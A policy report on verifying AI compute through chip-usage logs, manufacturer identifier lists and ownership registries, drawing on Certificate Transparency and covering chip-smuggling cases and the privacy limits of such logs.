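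A dishonest owner could submit a false transcript, for example by claiming that a snapshot of a trained model shows its random starting weights. The owner could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known program generates from a short number. The verifier can then generate the same weights and check whether the run started from them.

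More elaborate forgeries are harder to rule out. Researchers have fooled an earlier method of checking training records, and Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem. The firmware can partly guard against forgery by logging a hash of the training data and settings when a run begins. At that point the owner can't know what the weights will be in later snapshots, so can't choose false data to fit them. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist when the run begins.

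### Inspecting a sample of chips

An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its firmware, but most ways of doing so leave damage. Shavit therefore wants inspectors to examine a random sample of chips. They would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The number of inspections depends mainly on the size of the run they are meant to catch. Suppose an owner has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the limit on training is just under 10²⁵ operations:

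- Running perfectly efficiently for a year, at least 314 of the chips would be needed to do that much work. A chip picked at random therefore has a 0.314% chance of being one of them.
- A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month.
- Each inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, and 771 inspections over the year have a 90% chance of finding some.

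This calculation assumes a run that reaches at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of the run would show a model that was still legal. For a limit of about 10²⁶ operations, the same owner would face 60 inspections a year. Catching a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 24,300 inspections, nearly a quarter of the owner's chips.

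Shavit published only a design. Nvidia has already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, but logging firmware would also need the location of the weights in memory. The same chips run climate models and other programs that have no weights, and the firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and the log would provide no evidence of what those chips had done. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that developing this kind of logging would take one to five years, and rated its feasibility as medium.

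### Counting operations

If the rule limits the amount of computing, a log could record that amount directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes signed measurements, in which a meter in the chip would count clock cycles or some other measure of activity, and the chip would sign each reading with its own key. An entry would contain the chip's identity, the period and the count, so an outsider would learn how active the chip had been but not what it was computing. An owner who altered the meter or extracted the key could log any count.

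In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose giving this job to a small, separate computer beside the AI chip, which they call a guarantee processor. They call the whole system FlexHEG. An enclosure around the hardware would show signs of any attempt to open it. Chipmakers keep the designs of their AI chips secret, but a guarantee processor could be simple enough to publish in full, so outsiders could check it for hidden functions. The network card is one promising place for it, because data passing between servers goes through the card.

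Readings from single chips don't show how many operations went into one model, because thousands of chips may work on it and pass results back and forth. If each chip adds the totals it receives to its own, the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The result took 3,000 operations, but if each message carried only a running total, chip A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 it received and get 5,000.

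Petrie and Aarne's design avoids this by keeping a separate count for every chip that contributed:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches a list of all the sessions that contributed to the data, with the count for each.
3. The receiving chip's guarantee processor adds any new sessions to its own list. If a session is already there, the processor keeps the higher of the two counts.

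In the example, chip A gets back a list with 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for chip B. Its own list already includes the 2,000, so they are counted only once and the total is 3,000. A list for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data that AI chips typically exchange.

When a finished model leaves the system, a guarantee processor can sign a certificate containing the list. If a developer combines two models, an auditor can compare their lists and count any shared work only once.

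An owner could still try to reset the count by training a model up to the limit, saving it, and loading it into a new session as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the list also records the hash and size of all data loaded from outside. An auditor could inspect that data and vouch for it, or the rules could require proof that it already existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per session and a delay of three months, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting.

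Petrie and Aarne suggest a public blockchain as one way to prove how old the data is. A log like those for certificates could work just as well if independent witnesses countersigned its tree heads and recorded the time. The log would be useful even if nobody monitored its entries, because it would only have to show that a hash was in it by a certain date.

### What a count leaves out

The list covers only work that influenced the final data through messages between chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that it could miss failed attempts to produce synthetic training examples, because a chip might never send those to another chip.

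The count can also be higher than the developer's own figure for honest reasons, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector would have to work out whether the difference came from ordinary repetition or a hidden job.

A guarantee processor could keep a fuller record, including the programs the chip runs and samples of its memory. The owner might share the whole record with an auditor, release it after a delay to protect recent trade secrets, or keep it sealed until an incident, like an aircraft's black box. The most private option is a signed certificate stating only that the owner has followed a particular rule.

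In April 2025, the hardware was an early prototype that measured power use. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a full version would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop. It could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to add to existing chips, but would take longer if chipmakers had to build it in.

The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on a software version for existing hardware. In EQTY Lab's system, keys inside the processors sign a record of the software and data that a developer loads for training. This makes the record harder to fake, but the developer can still run other software without recording it. Nvidia's supporting technology was also limited to one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

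### Recording network traffic

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that totals may be too coarse for an agreement between rival states. Cankaya, who also wrote the blog post about TSMC's production records, gives the example of a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns. A government could break that ban with an approved model and an ordinary amount of computing, so Cankaya wants evidence of every use of a model.

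The design assumes that neither government trusts chips made by the other. It leaves the AI chips alone and records the data that enters and leaves a group of servers. For a single request from a user, this works as follows:

1. The request arrives over a network cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A device called a tap receives a copy of all the traffic on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches and signs the hashes. It can't tell where one request ends and the next begins.
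3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the owner and the verifier both receive them. Each side records the time of arrival. The tap doesn't send times of its own, because a dishonest tap could hide stolen data in the last digits.
4. The owner hashes a separate copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap sent only the correct hashes.
5. The owner stores the traffic, or keeps what is needed to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each group of hashes covers.

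The verifier receives a stream of hashes that reveals nothing about the content. The owner may label groups of hashes, for example as covering an answer to a user or a file download. The verifier doesn't have to trust these labels, because a later check can test them.

Hashes could still go missing on their way to the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign the top hashes of Merkle mountain ranges, a variant of the tree used in certificate logs. The verifier could then detect a missing hash.

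### Running a sample again

The verifier can pick any of the hashes at random, even long afterwards, and demand a check. The owner must then load the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. The set has at least three computers, so that the owner, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the request on the same model, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. Software then looks for violations of the agreement. The result leaves the sealed area only if all the computers agree, and it is normally just a list of the hashes that passed.

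An owner who can't supply traffic that matches the hashes fails the check. A different answer is harder to interpret because either a false record or a technical fault could cause it. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating such cases to the negotiators.

AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Repeating a calculation exactly requires knowing the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, so the owner has to record only that one continuously. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software that is not yet efficient.

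The verifier can learn a lot from a small sample of records, by the same calculation that applies to Chrome's spot checks on certificates. If 1% of the records hide a violation and every check of such a record exposes it, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% do, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many chips the owner has.

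But the number of violations that could escape notice grows with activity. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million. Cankaya relies on deterrence, because a government that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid being caught even once.

Taps are much better suited to checking how people use a finished model than to checking training. Chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data, and tapping the connections between them is difficult and expensive. The alternative is to treat the training cluster as one sealed group and tap only its outside connections.

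Some of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its trading network. But Cankaya knew of no commercial tap that could hash traffic at full speed with such simple hardware. Nobody had yet built a fixed-hardware version of the filter that removes hidden signals from the traffic, and engineers still had to test the system of processors that check each other.

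### The operator's own register

The quickest option is for a data centre's operator to keep a register of what its chips are doing. In the low-detail version that Scher and Thiergart describe, each entry gives the model, the project, the size of the job, and whether the chips were training the model or running it. Each entry is an unverified claim by the operator, even if the operator signs it. An outsider with access to the register could read a summary of the data centre's work.

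Measurements of power use or network activity could back up the entries, but a determined operator could probably fake both. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could slow training by around 20% to make it look like ordinary use of a finished model. The operator could also record one large training run as many small ones. Scher and Thiergart conclude that this kind of register doesn't provide strong guarantees.

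The detailed version contains full training transcripts like those in Shavit's design. Scher and Thiergart rated it as highly feasible and thought it would take less than a year to set up. Checking transcripts without exposing secrets is harder. They estimated that a data centre secure enough for both sides to trust would take one to six years, and doubted whether anyone could ever prove that a transcript was the only possible explanation for a snapshot.

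An operator could therefore start a register soon, but for several years it would be little more than the self-reporting that governments already rely on. Putting hashes of the entries in a public log would improve it in one respect, because the operator could no longer change them later. If it registered a job in March as answering customers' questions, it couldn't relabel the job as a small training run when an inspector became suspicious in June.

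Committing owners to a record early also helps the verifier because methods of checking improve. Shavit notes that owners would have to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will use. Cankaya makes a similar point about software, noting that inspectors could re-examine old traffic with better tools. A false record would therefore have to pass tests that don't exist yet. Later checks are possible only if the owner still has the underlying data, so the rules would have to specify how long to keep it.

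### How big the log would be

Suppose a log covers a million chips and each chip adds one 200-byte entry an hour. Each entry would have room for the chip's identity, the start and end times, a count of operations, a hash of the detailed records for that hour, and a signature.

The log would gain 24 million entries a day, or 4.8 gigabytes. After a year it would hold about 8.8 billion entries and take up about 1.75 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An inclusion proof for any entry would need at most 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes. A monitor could keep up with the new entries over a connection of less than half a megabit per second.

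That is more than twice as many new entries a day as Sectigo's Tiger2026h2 log was gaining in July 2026, but the chip log's entries would take up much less space than certificates and their chains.

The size depends on how much detail goes into the log. The table shows the amounts for a million chips:

| What each chip logs | Entries a day | Data a day |
|---|---|---|
| A 200-byte snapshot entry every ten days | 100,000 | 20 megabytes |
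| A 200-byte summary every hour | 24 million | 4.8 gigabytes |
| The same summary with a post-quantum signature (ML-DSA-44) | 24 million | about 61 gigabytes |
| A description of every program the chip runs | 864 billion | 864 terabytes |

The last row uses Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate that a chip runs ten small programs a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. Storing all these descriptions in a public log would be impractical and would reveal the owner's secrets. But the owner can keep the descriptions and publish only a hash of them in each hourly entry, which brings the log back to 4.8 gigabytes a day.

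The owner would still have to pay to store the private records. One saved copy of a large model can take terabytes, and a month of program descriptions for a million chips would take about 26,000 terabytes. The cost might limit how long owners can keep their records, but the log's own size is not an obstacle.

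## How would anyone know that a chip is missing from the log?

Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but an AI chip works just as well without a log entry. The log's proofs show that nobody has removed an entry, not that every chip has one. Inspecting a random sample of an owner's chips won't reveal unlogged ones if the owner keeps them at a site the inspectors don't know about. Outsiders need a separate count of the chips that exist, which is easiest to make at the factory.

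### Identifiers burned into the silicon

Chipmakers produce many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. Cankaya's blog post about TSMC describes an industry standard that gives each die a number called an electronic chip ID (ECID). The ECID typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, so no two dies have the same one.

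The factory writes the number by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon before packaging the die. Nobody can restore a blown fuse. A smuggler could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to any chosen number would mean rebuilding the circuit. That requires removing the package and cutting into the die with an ion beam, and a laboratory can look for signs that someone has opened and resealed a chip.

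An inspector can read a chip's ID number by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. But the number isn't secret, so a cheap programmable part on a fake board could send a real chip's number. A chip that could sign a fresh random message with its own private key would be much harder to imitate.

### What TSMC would publish

Cankaya's proposal is modeled on Certificate Transparency. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, would put its list of chip identifiers in a Merkle tree and publish only the new top hash after each batch, keeping the identifiers and the batch size secret. Cankaya has no confirmation from TSMC that it keeps such a list, but considers it almost certain.

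The hash would protect the list from tampering by people inside the company. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. An employee working with smugglers could also delete the stolen chips from the production database. A hash published beforehand would expose the change to any inspector who later received the list. Cankaya argues that TSMC should start publishing hashes now, because a hash published before a dispute is harder to dismiss as the result of political pressure.

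The commitment is much weaker than a public certificate log. TSMC's hash wouldn't reveal the number of chips or their identifiers to the public, so only inspectors with access to the list could use the hash to look for missing chips. The hash also wouldn't show where any chip had gone.

The hashes also wouldn't show that the list was honest to begin with. TSMC could leave out a secret batch, and every later hash would still be consistent with the first. Cankaya considers this contrived, because somebody would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and then prevent anyone from blowing the whistle. That argument is good for chips that already exist but weaker for future ones, because a government that expected a treaty to rely on TSMC's list would have a reason to press for chips that weren't on it. Inspectors would need to compare the list with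 other factory records, such as how many wafers entered production.

The list would count dies, not finished products. Some dies fail later tests, and Nvidia's B200 combines two in one package, so inspectors would also need records from the packaging stage. Chips from other manufacturers, including those made for Huawei in China, would need separate lists.

### Recording who owns each chip

A government or another body could track chips after they leave the factory by keeping a registry of owners, an idea set out in a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced AI chips at the time, and the chips already carried unique numbers. The registry would list each chip's number and owner, update the owner at every sale, and record which chips were damaged or retired. Countries already keep similar records of cars, company shares and nuclear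 material.

The buyer and seller should both have to confirm each sale. Otherwise, a company could claim to have sold chips that it had kept. Cankaya points to a 2019 method by Zhang and Guin in which every company that handles a chip signs the chip's identifier when passing the chip on. The signatures form a chain from the factory to the data centre, and a break in the chain shows who last admitted to having the chip.

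The registry would also need a rule for small buyers. Exempting them would spare universities and small firms a lot of paperwork, but smugglers could then split a large order among many small buyers. Renting causes a different problem, because the company that owns a chip often doesn't decide what it computes.

### Subtracting the chips in the log

With a list of chips made, inspectors can look for the ones that are missing. The figures here are invented:

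| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 |
| In the usage log | 950,000 |
| Certified destroyed | 20,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 30,000 |

Many of the 30,000 may have an innocent explanation. Some will be in transit or in warehouses, and others will have broken without anyone recording it. But 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their maximum speed for a year, could perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 40 times the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations over a year, inspectors would have to reduce the number of unexplained chips to below about 8,000, or 0.8% of the total.

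With identifiers, inspectors can match the log against the manufacturer's list chip by chip instead of only subtracting totals. They can then identify which 30,000 chips are missing from the log and, if there is a registry, the last known owner of each. They can also catch an owner who pads the log with made-up chips, whose identifiers won't be on the manufacturer's list.

Matching the lists won't expose a company that secretly sends 5,000 chips abroad but keeps logging their real identifiers, or one that falsely certifies that the chips were destroyed. Inspectors therefore have to visit the data centre and read the identifiers from the chips. If 5% of the logged chips aren't there, inspectors who look for 59 chips picked at random from the log have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

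### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

An American smuggling case shows what can happen when inspectors rely on labels. US rules prohibit sending advanced AI chips to China without a licence. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers that contained these chips. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer, and claimed to be their final user. A shipping company allegedly repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

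The men allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. That December, just before a US government inspection, a security camera recorded people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

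One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

An ownership registry alone would probably not have exposed this, because the buyer was a real company that claimed to have the servers. Reading the chips' identifiers should have exposed it, because a dummy has no working chip to read. A smuggler could respond by building dummies that return the right identifiers, but that takes more work and skill than moving a sticker.

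Prosecutors have brought other large cases. In October, the Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

### A real gap of 50,000 chips

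Subtracting the chips found at a company from the chips it imported gives a rough estimate of how many are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes figures showing that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

The difference of 50,000 doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and calculations by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, allow for the possibility that none did. Company records may not settle whether they did. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed that may have ties to China. Prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed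 and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 8 December 2026).

### How many chips have been smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

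The estimate combines two methods. One starts with public allegations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI then lowers the figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each is likely to sell, and gives about 700,000.

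The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate is its assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central guess is that about a quarter has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers rates as low as 10%. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, has similar limits. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is about 169,000, but its grey-market method builds on the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide.

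Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, although countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that only pass through a port.

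A complete count of chips would replace some of this guesswork. The number unaccounted for would be the most that could have been smuggled, as long as inspectors had confirmed that the logged chips were really there.

### Hidden work in a known data centre

Even when every chip's owner and address are known, the log may leave out some of what the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats detecting these omissions as a separate task from finding secret data centres. A government that wants to cheat will either leave work out of the log or hide a data centre, whichever is easier to get away with, so strict checks on one do little good if checks on the other are weak.

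To find hidden work in a data centre that the owner has declared, inspectors compare what the chips appear to be doing with what the owner says they are doing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this.

Each chip's firmware could sign and report a record of every job. This would give the most detailed view, but independent researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

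Inspectors could also use network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, to check whether the declared jobs account for that data. Covering every connection in a data centre would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced networking equipment. The copies are also useless if the owner encrypts the traffic and keeps the key.

Power meters and other sensors are simpler. Hidden work should make the declared jobs look too slow, or make the chips use more electricity than those jobs need. But the readings are imprecise, and if the estimate could be wrong by 5%, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, enough for more than 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Better accuracy might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. Baker and colleagues therefore consider sensors most suitable where a little undeclared computing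 would not be a serious concern.

### Hidden data centres

Meters and network devices can't find a data centre that nobody has declared. To find one, Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory until their destruction. The manufacturer's list would give inspectors a complete set to sample from. Chips already in use are harder to track, because inspectors would have to trace them retroactively, and some owners may have no records or may not want to share them.

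Inspectors can also look for the buildings that house unlogged chips. Satellite images can show large construction sites and waste heat, and suppliers' records can show who has bought cooling equipment. Inspections during construction could reveal hidden rooms in a data centre that the owner has declared. But an owner could build underground, underwater or inside an ordinary-looking factory, or divide the chips among many sites too small to attract attention.

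Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to train large models across several small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to check small data centres as well as large ones. Tracing individual chips would still work, because it doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

A lock built into the chip could slow or stop it unless it regularly received approval. A hidden site without approval would then be almost as useless as an unlogged certificate. Engineers would first have to make the lock secure against an owner who can take the chip apart, and older chips would have no lock. Whoever controlled the approvals could also use them to shut down a rival's data centres.

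The remaining methods rely on people. A secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 287 to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner than the technical methods because they need no new hardware. But a government could limit a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, that team can get smaller.

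## Who could check a chip log whose entries are secret?

Websites send their certificates to every visitor, so a public log of certificates reveals little that site owners were trying to hide. A detailed record of an AI chip could reveal who rents it, how its owner trains models and how much spare computing power the owner has. Chip owners would want to keep most of this secret, which would prevent the public from checking the records for breaches. Inspectors with special access would have to do most of the checking, and they would have to rely on random samples.

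### What the certificate logs gave away

Even certificates reveal more than their owners expect. Companies often use a separate name for each service, such as mail.example.com, so a list of a company's names roughly shows what it runs. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, collected every name in the logs up to 26 April 2018. Some of the most common prefixes, such as "cpanel", belonged to server management pages, which are attractive targets for password guessing.

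The researchers then guessed names they had not seen by combining the common prefixes with a list of known domains. This made 210.7 million candidates, and DNS servers returned an address for 80.3 million of them. Some servers return an address for any name, so the researchers also tried random prefixes, which got 61.5 million replies. Subtracting these left 18.8 million newly discovered names, only 1.1 million of which were in a large existing collection.

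The researchers also obtained certificates, as a trap, for 11 random names that they had published nowhere else. Strangers' computers began looking up each name between 73 seconds and about three minutes after it appeared in a log. Within about two hours, computers had tried to connect to nine of the names. One machine tried 30 network ports, probably looking for a weakness.

The logs' openness also helped defenders. Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 domain names in the logs that seemed to imitate Apple, PayPal, Microsoft, Google or eBay, probably to steal passwords.

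A chip log could leak information in a similar way even if its entries never described a job. If 50,000 of a company's chips went from idle to fully busy on the same morning, competitors could guess that a large training run had started, and they would later see when it ended.

### Why browsers refused to hide names

Some CAs and site owners wanted to hide parts of domain names in the logs, and Symantec ran a special log, Deneb, for this purpose. But hiding too much would have defeated the point of logging. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, gave the example of an entry that shows only "*.?.com". It could belong to any company with a .com address, so no owner could recognise a false entry.

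Sleevi suggested a compromise that would let a company hide the first part of top.secret.example.com but not of mail.example.com. Different teams may run a company's mail and its website, and each must be able to spot a false certificate for its own service.

Stradling and Messeri (2017) drafted a method that replaced the hidden part of a name with its hash. The owner could hash the names it used and look for matches. But an attacker could do the same with common words and numbers, so the method protected only names that were hard to guess. Anyone who came across the full certificate could also submit it to a log. The draft expired in July 2017 without becoming a standard.

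By then Google had made clear that it opposed hiding names. In *Announcement*, a discussion of Chrome's plan to require logging, one participant concluded that hiding them "is not supported - period". Chrome's developers explain in their guide to Certificate Transparency that attackers and untrustworthy CAs could also hide false certificates this way. Site owners who want secrecy can use a wildcard certificate, which covers many names without listing them, or a private certificate that never enters a public log. A chip log couldn't offer similar options, because they would exempt secret work, which most needs checking.

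In *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017) proposed a stronger method. The log would show example.com and a commitment to the hidden part of the name, calculated with a random number so that nobody could find the name by guessing. The website would send the hidden part and the random number to each visitor's browser, which would check them against the commitment. The owner could monitor the log by counting the certificates for its domain. If it had ordered 12 and the log contained 13, it would know there was a problem.

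Many chip records would be easy to guess, such as "chip 4711, 14:00 to 15:00, idle", so their commitments would need random numbers too. If every chip had to add an entry each hour, anyone could count the entries and see that a chip with 23 for a day was missing one, without reading any of them. But publishing entries under each chip's identity would reveal how many chips the owner has.

### Four degrees of openness

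Some of the secrecy is justified. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors who check training records need access to code, which a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. But companies can also use confidentiality to avoid scrutiny. Hicks notes that Uber cited privacy when drivers sought information about the system that managed them. The rules therefore shouldn't let owners decide what stays secret.

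| What the log publishes | Who can detect a breach | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full entries | Anyone who knows what an entry should contain | False entries that look plausible |
| Totals only | Anyone with a separate estimate of the total | Forbidden work within a normal total |
| Commitments, with the records disclosed later | Inspectors who can demand the records | Breaches outside the records they check |
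| Zero-knowledge proofs | Anyone, for the rule that the proof covers | Breaches of other rules, and false measurements |

**Full entries** would let the most people check the log. A cloud customer could compare it with its bills, and researchers could look for one training run spread over several companies. But publishing data doesn't mean anyone will use it. Hicks cites a study of English local authorities, which found that accountability weakened after a duty to publish data replaced formal audits.

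**Totals** protect secrets better, but they reveal little about individual jobs. Suppose a company reports 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. A regulator could check whether the figure fits the company's electricity use and number of chips. But it couldn't tell whether the company had trained one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations or thirty with 10²⁵ each.

Commitments let the public see that a record exists and when the owner committed to it, but only inspectors can demand the record itself. Everyone else has to trust the inspectors unless the owner eventually publishes the records. Publishing after a year or two might protect recent trade secrets while still letting researchers discover old breaches, though too late to stop them.

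**A zero-knowledge proof** lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Eskandarian and colleagues designed one for browsers that hold a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) for a certificate missing from the log. Their proof requires a modified log that lists entries in time order. The browser proves that the SCT's time falls between those of two neighbouring entries, so the missing certificate should be between them. The browser's maker learns that the log has omitted a certificate, but not which site the user visited.

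The proof is about 330 kilobytes and takes around five seconds to create and three to check. Its secrecy limits investigators, who know that something is missing but not what.

A chip owner could use a similar method to prove that the operations in its secret records add up to less than a limit. Proving that the chips carried out a declared training run is much harder. In 2023, Shavit considered the available methods too inefficient for the largest models. In the 2026 design, Cankaya still relies on sealed computers for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice if they mature. A proof of the total would also depend on accurate records, because the owner could validly prove a false total if a chip's meter counted too few operations.

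### Could each owner check its own entries?

Messaging apps can let people check a log without showing them everyone else's data. When someone starts an encrypted chat, the app gets the other person's public key from the company's server. Whoever controls the server could send their own key instead, read the messages and pass them on. A system called key transparency puts everyone's keys in a tamper-evident log so that users can notice a false key listed under their name.

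WhatsApp (2023) described a version in which each lookup returns a proof that the key is in the directory, and users can request the history of their own keys. Meta's *key transparency comes to messenger* (2025) announced the same approach for Messenger. Signal launched its version in August 2026, and Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, explains how it works:

1. Signal records each new key in a log and updates an index, which makes it quick to find a particular account. Phone numbers, usernames and keys are scrambled, so auditors can't read them.
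2. Each user's app regularly looks up the user's own account and checks that the key is correct.
3. A contact can look up the same account. Both searches follow the same path through the log, so the contact finds an entry that the owner's app has also checked. In a log with a billion entries, the search takes about 30 steps.
4. Auditors check that Signal has only added entries, and sign the result.

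Signal's app requires recent signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits (2026) estimates that a malicious server could keep up a split view for at most a week before users began to see warnings. But the auditors can't tell whether a new key is genuine, because a false key looks the same to them as one from a user who has just bought a new phone.

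*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) describes efficient searching as the critical improvement over Certificate Transparency. Users can find every entry about themselves without downloading the whole log, and the operator can refuse to show them entries about other people. In Certificate Transparency, site owners have to read entire logs or rely on search services that may miss entries.

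A chip log could work the same way. Each owner would look up the entries for its own chips every day, and inspectors would have access to the entries for all chips. This would help expose cloned identities, because if a smuggler built a fake server that used a real chip's identifier, the fake's entries would appear under the real owner's chip. The owner could also recognise entries from a stolen chip if the thief kept logging.

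In a messaging app's key log, the person who checks an entry is the one a false key would harm. But a chip owner that hides a forbidden training run already knows that its entries are false, could benefit from them, and won't report itself. The false entries could harm competitors or the public, who can't check them because they don't know what the entries should contain.

Cloud customers are closer to the users of a messaging app, because they know which chips they rented and for how long. A provider might hide its own training run by recording that a customer used 1,000 chips for a week. If the customer had rented only 800, it could notice the difference. This check would fail if the customer was helping the provider, or if the provider had invented the customer.

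### Who has the knowledge, motive and access?

A good monitor knows what an entry should contain, has a reason to report a false one, and can see the evidence. Google meets all three conditions when it searches certificate logs for its own name. Each likely monitor of a chip log would fail at least one of them.

| Possible monitor | Useful knowledge | Motive to report a breach | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
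| Chip makers | Which chips they made and sold | Weak, because the owners are their customers | Usually little after the sale |
| Cloud customers | What they ran on rented chips | Strong if a false entry harms them | Their own entries |
| Regulators | What the rules allow and what owners have declared | Legal duty | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| Rival states | Intelligence about the owner | Strong, but they may exaggerate | Little without an agreement |
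| Researchers | How to find suspicious patterns | Curiosity and reputation | Published entries |
| Insiders | What the chips really did | Conscience or a reward, against loyalty and fear | Direct |

Outside researchers would lose the most from secrecy. Strangers reported the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 because they could read the log's entries. They couldn't have reported them if the log had listed only cryptographic commitments.

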